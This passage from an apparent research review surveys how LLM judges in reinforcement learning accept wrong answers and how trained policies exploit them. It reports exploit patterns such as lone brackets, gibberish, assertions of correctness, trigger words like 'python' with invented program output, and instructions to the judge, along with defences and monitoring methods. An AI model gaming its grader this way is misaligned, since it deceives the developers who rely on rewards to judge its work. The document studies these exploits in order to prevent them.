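With reasoning, all four judges accepted the most of these outputs on the easy GSM8K problems and the fewest on the hard AIME problems. This would fit judges that solve the problem themselves and approve whenever their own result matches the reference, since they can solve far more of the easy problems. Reasoning therefore gave Qwen2.5-7B, which had been fairly strict without it, a way to wrongly accept outputs.

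The verdict-only results for the Llama models need another explanation. Llama 3 8B accepted 82% on AIME, but a model of that size could solve very few of these problems, especially without writing out its working. These judges may have checked only whether the prompt contained a plausible answer, which it did because it included the reference.

Both explanations imply that removing the question should lower the false positive rate, and on mathematics it did. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also cause false positives there.

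Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the prompt when grading mathematics. But a judge sometimes needs the question to recognise a right answer, such as the response "stopped" to the question about two clocks. They don't report how many more right answers the judges rejected without the question.

### Training on truncated responses

Zhao and colleagues also trained two verifiers, called Master-RM, to reject responses without content. They started from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 more:

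1. They sampled 20,000 questions from the existing set.
2. GPT-4o mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates the task without solving anything.
4. They labeled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined set to output the verdict alone.

The smaller verifier accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average, and the larger one 0.8%. None of the ten were in the training data. Both verifiers still agreed closely with people on ordinary responses, so they hadn't simply learned to reject more.

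Most of the improvement seems to come from the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, an earlier verifier trained from Qwen2.5-7B on those examples alone, accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning. Adding the extra sentences lowered the average to 0.1% and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The drop in the highest rate could matter more in training, where a policy can find the verifier's weakest point and exploit it on every question.

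Zhao and colleagues tested the verifiers only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against them. Six of the ten test responses are also openings of solutions, the general kind of text that the added training data taught the verifiers to reject. The results don't show whether Master-RM would reject gibberish, invented context or code-like text. Zhao and colleagues say that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, still need study.

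### A better verifier and a worse reward

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, which raised its precision and recall on answers that the rules had rejected. They then trained policies against a hybrid of the rules and the fine-tuned verifier. An earlier hybrid, which used the verifier before fine-tuning, had improved on rules alone.

On DeepScaleR, training looked normal until about step 450. Then the training reward surged, while the oracle reward, for which GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, did not follow and later fell steeply. The policy's benchmark scores collapsed as well. The same thing happened earlier on the two other datasets:

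| Training data | Rewards diverge at about | Score with rules alone | Score with the fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | step 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | step 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | step 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how far the policy's score eventually fell. On WebInstruct-Verified, even the best score was slightly below the 36.4 the policy scored before training.

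In most of the exploits, the policy either gave a single symbol, such as a bracket, as its answer or wrote long stretches of meaningless text. The rules were very unlikely to accept either, but in this hybrid the verifier model's judgment is final for any answer the rules reject.

GPT-4o isn't an ideal oracle for this kind of failure, because it accepted many responses without content in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Here it rejected enough such responses to make the gap obvious. If it accepted any, the true gap was larger.

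### Testing 13 kinds of false answer

After the collapse, Huang and colleagues tested other verifiers for the same weakness. They took 471 questions from DeepScaleR and devised 13 kinds of false answer. Some imitated what the policy had written, and others included formatting code, instructions to the judge, or a prefix asserting that the answer was correct. Each verifier graded one example of each kind for every question. The table gives the share of false answers accepted for five of the kinds.

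| Verifier | Assertion of correctness | Symbols | Gibberish | HTML or Markdown | Instructions to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 15.5% | 16.1% |
| General-Verifier | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 18.7% | 35.2% |
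| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The two xVerify models, which output a verdict without reasoning, accepted almost nothing. Qwen2.5-72B did about as well on these five kinds, so Huang and colleagues overstate their results when they describe all the generative verifiers as highly vulnerable. Size did not reliably protect a model, though. Over all 13 kinds, the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0%, compared with 1.2% for the general Qwen2.5-72B.

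Qwen2.5-72B's low rates seem to contradict the 66.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured for the same model. Differences in the prompts probably explain this. Huang and colleagues normally showed only the two answers to models without fine-tuning, and when Zhao and colleagues removed the question, their rates on mathematics were also near zero. Huang and colleagues' prompt also includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, though a similar instruction failed in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

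Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made their verifier more fragile, and it did accept four of the five kinds more often. But the first two rows also differ in their prompts. The fine-tuned version's prompt normally included the question as well, which may account for part of the increase. Fine-tuning also halved the verifier's acceptance of gibberish, even though gibberish was one of the two things the policy learned to write.

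The original model was therefore almost as easy to fool as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy didn't exploit it in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness, but this is not very convincing, because the same kind of policy found it in the fine-tuned version. One training run without exploitation doesn't show that a verifier is safe.

### Why xVerify resisted

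Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's resistance. One is that a discriminative verifier doesn't write the reasoning that a false answer can steer in a generative verifier. The other is that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore features that don't affect correctness, such as style.

Zhao and colleagues' results contradict the first explanation if it means that leaving out the reasoning is enough to protect a judge. They call all their judges generative reward models, but the general-purpose ones could output only "yes" or "no", so they graded like discriminative verifiers as defined here. Llama 3 70B still accepted 80.6% of the responses that had no content. In Su's experiment, layout swayed GPT-4o even though it could output only ten tokens, too few for any reasoning.

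Reasoning can either cause or prevent grading errors. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. But on a set of factual and common-sense questions, reasoning with a majority vote lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3%.

The second explanation fits better. Like xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM learned from large sets of labeled verdicts and output only a verdict, and all three resisted the attacks well. General-Verifier and Huang and colleagues' own verifier also learned from examples of grading, but they wrote out their reasoning and did much worse. So a verifier may need both training on verdicts and verdict-only output to resist the attacks well.

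However, the verifiers also learned from different examples, which alone could explain the differences. xVerify's training data may have contained more malformed answers. A fair test would fine-tune the same model on the same graded responses twice, once with reasoning and once without, but neither paper reports this test.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B in the hybrid verifier, in the same set-up where their own verifier had failed. The training reward stayed close to the oracle reward throughout, and the policy's AIME 2024 score was highest at the end, around step 550.

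This result only weakly supports the probe. The run continued for about 100 steps past the point where the other verifier had failed. Runs with General-Verifier also showed no sign of exploitation, although it was vulnerable in the probe, so a run without exploitation could mean either that the verifier is robust or that the policy missed its weakness. All the verifiers in these training runs had at most 3 billion parameters, and the only policy was Qwen2.5-7B. A stronger policy might find false answers that xVerify accepts and that are unlike any of the 13 kinds.

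## When training exploits a verifier's errors

Some of the policies in these runs learned to exploit their judge's weakness, while others trained with judges that were about as weak never did. Much depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or are triggered by a pattern that the policy can produce in its answers.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong response with probability *f* and rejects each right one with probability *g*, whatever else the response contains. A right response then earns 1 − *g* on average and a wrong one earns *f*. If a share *c* of the policy's responses are right, the average reward is

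$$c(1-g) + (1-c)f = f + (1-f-g)\,c.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant *f* and leaves the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong responses, *J* = 1 − *f* − *g*. The grader in the first section's example accepted 15% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, so its *J* is 0.8. If the policy's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its average reward rises from 0.63 to 0.71, a gain of 0.08 instead of the 0.10 an error-free verifier would give. If *J* is 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong responses equally often and the policy learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, training makes wrong responses more likely.

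GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on how many responses the verifier accepts. The next table shows the resulting average difference in advantage between right and wrong responses, calculated for large groups.

| Verifier | Policy right 10% of the time | Policy right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| *f* = 15%, *g* = 5% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
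| *f* = 5%, *g* = 15% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Both faulty verifiers have a *J* of 0.8, but false positives weaken the signal more on hard questions and false negatives weaken it more on easy ones.

Few experiments have measured this. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), compared the two kinds of error on programming tasks with *J* fixed at 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives and 20.8 with no errors. At scores this low, most responses were presumably wrong, so the greater harm from false positives agrees with the table. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, cite an experiment on GSM8K in which false negatives did more damage. That would also agree with the table, since GSM8K is easy for most current models, but two results are weak evidence.

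In theory, random errors with a positive *J* only slow learning. In practice they can also lower the final score, because training stops after a fixed number of steps and often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The formula also doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, since *J* was still 0.4.

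### Errors that the policy can trigger

The derivation assumed that *f* stays the same throughout training. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any response containing a certain word, and that 2% of the policy's responses contain it. Then *f* is about 0.02 and *J* is about 0.98, close to the ideal value of 1. But on a question that the policy gets right 20% of the time, the average reward is 0.2 for a response without the word and 1 for a response with it. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises *f*. Once every response contains the word, *f* is 1, *J* is 0 and all the rewards are equal.

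Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check without error. They added one kind of error at a time to the checker and trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows how many of 500 new sums the trained models got right, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

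| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
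| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did fairly little damage for their size, though rejecting half of the right answers lowered OLMo3-7B's score by more than 13 points. The more damaging kind of random error differed between the two models, even though *J* is 0.5 for both kinds.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned to write different things along with them. In the "Certainly" run, they opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum properly. Training stalled because nearly every response earned the reward, right or wrong. In the "python" run, they wrote a short program and made up its output, because they had no way to run it. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave −33.054. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the sums right, and 53.3% when sampled less randomly, so the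 "python" run destroyed an ability the model already had.

A verifier with fewer false positives can also do more harm. OLMo3-7B's accuracy stalled when the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, whether above or below it. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted close answers only above the correct one or only below it. This reduced the number of wrong answers accepted at the start, but final accuracy was lower, apparently because the reward pushed the model's estimates to one side.

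The formula can also be too pessimistic. In another experiment, the checker rejected every response written in English. Almost all the right answers were in English at first, so *J* was close to zero, but the models could learn from the few exceptions. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then learned to do the sums. OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Training was slow at first for both models and then recovered. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, however, the policy has no accepted kind of answer to switch to.

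These patterns held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model. But the task is simple, the errors are artificial, and real verifiers probably have several weaknesses at once.

### Why some triggers spread

To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. For a phrase *t*, they took the set *S*ₜ of responses that contained it before training and averaged the advantages *A*\* that a perfect verifier would have given them:

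$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i.$$

They call this the conditional advantage. It is positive if responses with the phrase are right more often than other responses to the same question. Four of the phrases show how it interacts with frequency:

| Phrase | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
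| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases appear in ordinary worked solutions, so the models kept doing the calculations and their accuracy stalled. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common. It disappeared during training and did almost no harm.

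This may be because right answers without such a phrase were more common to begin with and spread first. Once most responses earn a reward anyway, the phrase adds almost nothing. Egashira and colleagues instead attribute it to the perfect verifier's reward, which doesn't favour the phrase. That is less likely, because the policy was trained on the faulty verifier's reward, which always accepted it.

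The same reasoning may explain what happened when the trigger was unreliable. When the verifier accepted "python" 80% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger. A response that relies on the word at that rate earns 0.5 on average, which beats guessing at the start but is below average once the policy gets more than half the sums right. If the trigger always works, the reward for using it never falls below average. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but they calculate that quantity from a perfect verifier's verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.

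Whether a trigger works also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier had no errors.

### Predicting the first exploit

A judge's accuracy roughly indicates whether training with it will help. Gupta and Joshi report that in *VerifyBench*'s experiments (Yan and colleagues), training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A judge with 92% accuracy isn't necessarily safe, because accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses.

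Lyu and colleagues trained policies with judges well above that level. Six of their seven judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own answers, which corresponds to a *J* of 0.86 to 0.98 (*J* = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1). The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, still learned to exploit a judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems.

Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer, and how often the policy produced each kind. They multiply these by the number of responses per training step to get the pattern's exposure:

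$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy writes it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it}).$$

In one run, for example, the policy claimed to have analysed the problem with advanced algorithms in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted 61% of these. With 256 responses per step, about 3.3 received a reward this way. The judge accepted a bare assertion that the answer was correct more often, 90% of the time, but the policy wrote one in only 0.6% of responses, so about 1.4 per step were rewarded. The policy exploited the claim about advanced algorithms before it exploited the bare assertion.

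Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 runs. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6, and the policy's frequency alone in 2. Exploits began earlier when exposure was higher, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 was the first to be exploited in these runs.

None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to an exploit. The judges accepted over 60% of responses to these problems from the start, so an accepted exploit got an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8. On hard problems, the judges accepted about 20%, and the advantage was 1.7 to 2.0.

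These measurements also help explain why Huang and colleagues' policies exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the model it was fine-tuned from, although both failed many of the same tests. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned version accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Averaging acceptance rates over many strings can hide such a gap, but a policy can exploit a verifier with a single string that it sometimes writes. Although the fine-tuned version was more accurate, policies exploited it in all three hard runs and the original in one.

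Blocking the known exploit didn't help much. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to reject it in two of the runs, another pattern took over, 10 steps later than the original exploit had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In some other runs, a second pattern replaced the first after the first had spread, because the judge accepted the second even more often.

The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy these patterns in a short round of fine-tuning, though in some runs only 3% to 3.8% of the examples contained them. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of the patterns, and three control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The method therefore predicts which of several known patterns a policy will exploit first, but it can't reveal a pattern that nobody thought to test, such as the layout that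 fooled GPT-4o.

Some newer judges still accept these strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of them.

### Whether an imperfect verifier is good enough

In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models on programming tasks and reversed some of the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of that of a run without errors when up to 15% of the groups had all their rewards reversed.

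This result depends on reversing whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10% of the individual rewards, the loss was 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though fewer rewards were wrong. A likely reason is that when all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, their rewards are still equal after the whole group is reversed, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Reversing each reward with 10% probability rewards at least one wrong response in 57% of such groups, and GRPO gives that response a large advantage.

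Training with a real verifier also went much worse than training with artificial errors. The best score levelled off at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. So the paper's results support its title only for errors that don't depend on the response.

By contrast, training collapsed in experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The other five runs used the same judge and did not collapse.

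Policies don't exploit every false positive that follows a pattern, however. Another experiment in the survey used programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The training reward was 8.4 points too high, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the policy didn't learn to produce more of those wrong programs over 800 steps. The wrong programs probably had too little in common for the policy to learn a general trick.

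An imperfect verifier can therefore be good enough if its false positives share no feature that already sometimes appears in the policy's outputs. The overall error rate doesn't show whether they do.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't be guaranteed to detect an exploit from the rewards, responses and gradients that training produces. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones.

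The argument compares a situation in which every response the verifier accepts is right with one in which some of them are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the policy gets the same updates and writes the same responses. A monitoring program that sees only these rewards, updates and responses must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both situations. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based on this record alone is guaranteed to reduce the wrong responses without also reducing right ones.

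People and other programs can detect some of these exploits because they have information the verifier lacks. Anyone can see that a lone brace isn't the answer to a sum, and a sudden drop in response length is a good reason to inspect the responses. But recognising these signs requires some knowledge of what a right answer looks like, and a plausible wrong number gives no such sign.

Moya and colleagues also show that exploitation can reinforce itself, because wrong responses that the verifier accepts contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are. In a small simulation, they varied the initial share of accepted responses that were wrong. At 10%, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell. At 50%, accuracy fell from the beginning, while the reward kept rising.

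They then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to new prompts, of which only 2.2% were right.

Their remedy is to check some accepted responses with a grader that knows the truth. It works as follows:

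1. The training program calculates which change to the policy would make the wrong responses found by these checks less probable.
2. It removes any part of that change that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate grows.
3. It adds the rest to the ordinary update.

Because the verifier accepts every right response, making wrong responses less likely in this way makes right ones more likely. Accuracy reached 97.2% when all accepted responses were checked and 95.2% when a random quarter were. The task suited this method because all the wrong responses came from copying a hint and the checks were always correct. A policy with many unrelated exploits might need more checks.

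Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler approach, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten prevented most of the damage in runs that would otherwise have stalled. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept writing the trigger, but they also wrote correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and gave no signal, so the policies learned only from the steps graded by the perfect verifier.

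### Correcting the update for known error rates

If *f* and *g* are known, a training program can try to compensate for them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-f}{1-f-g}.$$

With *f* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.05, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.06 and a rejected one gets −0.19. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as with a perfect verifier. But if *J* is small, dividing by it makes the rewards very large and training unstable.

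The forward correction needs only *g*. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by *g* if the verifier accepts the response and by *g* − 1 if it rejects it. In the example, these factors are 0.05 and −0.95. Right responses then contribute nothing on average, and the policy learns by moving away from wrong ones.

Neither correction identifies which verdicts were wrong. Both subtract a constant from the reward, and the backward one also divides it by another constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't alter the average direction of the update, and dividing only changes its size. Egashira and colleagues say the method effectively changes the learning rate. GRPO's standardisation would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues feed the corrected values directly into the update. Some of the improvement over ordinary GRPO may therefore come from omitting standardisation.

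Still, when Cai and colleagues used TinyV's appeals to estimate *g* during training, the forward correction raised all four policies' average scores on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected rules. The estimate doesn't need to be very precise, since results hardly changed when they assumed values from 0.1 to 0.3 and the true *g* was 0.2.

They also tested errors that depended on the format of the answer, which breaks the assumption that error rates are constant. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3 before training and 17.6 after training without a correction, which is worse than the formula predicts for a positive *J*. It scored 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

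Nobody seems to have tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit, and there is little reason to expect either to work. If a trigger word occurs in 2% of responses at first, the estimate of *f* is 0.02, and the backward correction still gives a response with that word almost exactly the full reward. As the policy learns to use the word, *f* approaches 1 and the original estimate becomes useless. Measuring *f* again would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the correction would then divide by a number close to zero.

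A more direct approach is to retrain the judge on strings that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues did this, reducing the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and preventing all the collapses. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Measuring errors while the policy changes

A policy can change a verifier's error rates, so a developer has to measure them on the policy's current responses. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for every response in training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why access-control rules allowed or denied a request. A program could identify exactly which facts mattered for each decision.

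One of their faulty verifiers checked only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant facts did not lower the score. By the end of training, this verifier's average score was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When the exact score was used as the reward instead, it rose to 0.871. A typical response late in training with the faulty verifier cited eight facts when three were enough, which is similar to answering a question with a list that includes the right answer.

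Another verifier checked only the decision, not the reasons. It soon gave every response the full reward, and the model learned nothing on 137 of the 150 training steps. A high, flat reward can therefore mean that the model is no longer learning from the verifier's scores. The exact score showed both problems as they developed.

Arunkumar and colleagues could also predict these problems before training. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one, with ties counting as half. The rate was 20.8% for the first verifier and 50.4% for the second, which is no better than chance. The same test would be easy to run on a grader with gold answers, using hedged, empty and reformatted responses as the worse ones.

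Few tasks have a program that can score every response exactly, but a developer can have a more trusted grader check a random sample of accepted responses. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong response. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The sample should come from accepted responses because they include every false positive. Estimating false negatives requires a separate sample of rejected responses. The trusted grader must not share the training judge's weaknesses, or both graders' scores will rise when the model exploits them.

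Gupta and Joshi recommend that papers on this kind of training report, among other things:

- the verifier's version and extraction settings, and separately the grader used for evaluation
- its false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training
- the results of deliberate attempts to fool any model-based verifier
- an oracle reward next to the training reward
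- scores from the final checkpoint as well as the best one
- results from several random seeds and more than one family of models.

Measuring error rates only at the start and end of training seems too infrequent. In Egashira and colleagues' runs where the verifier accepted nearly right answers, the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50 of 500. Lyu and colleagues checked every ten steps, which was often enough to see one exploit replace another.

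Testing more model families may matter most for judging how well these findings generalise. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.
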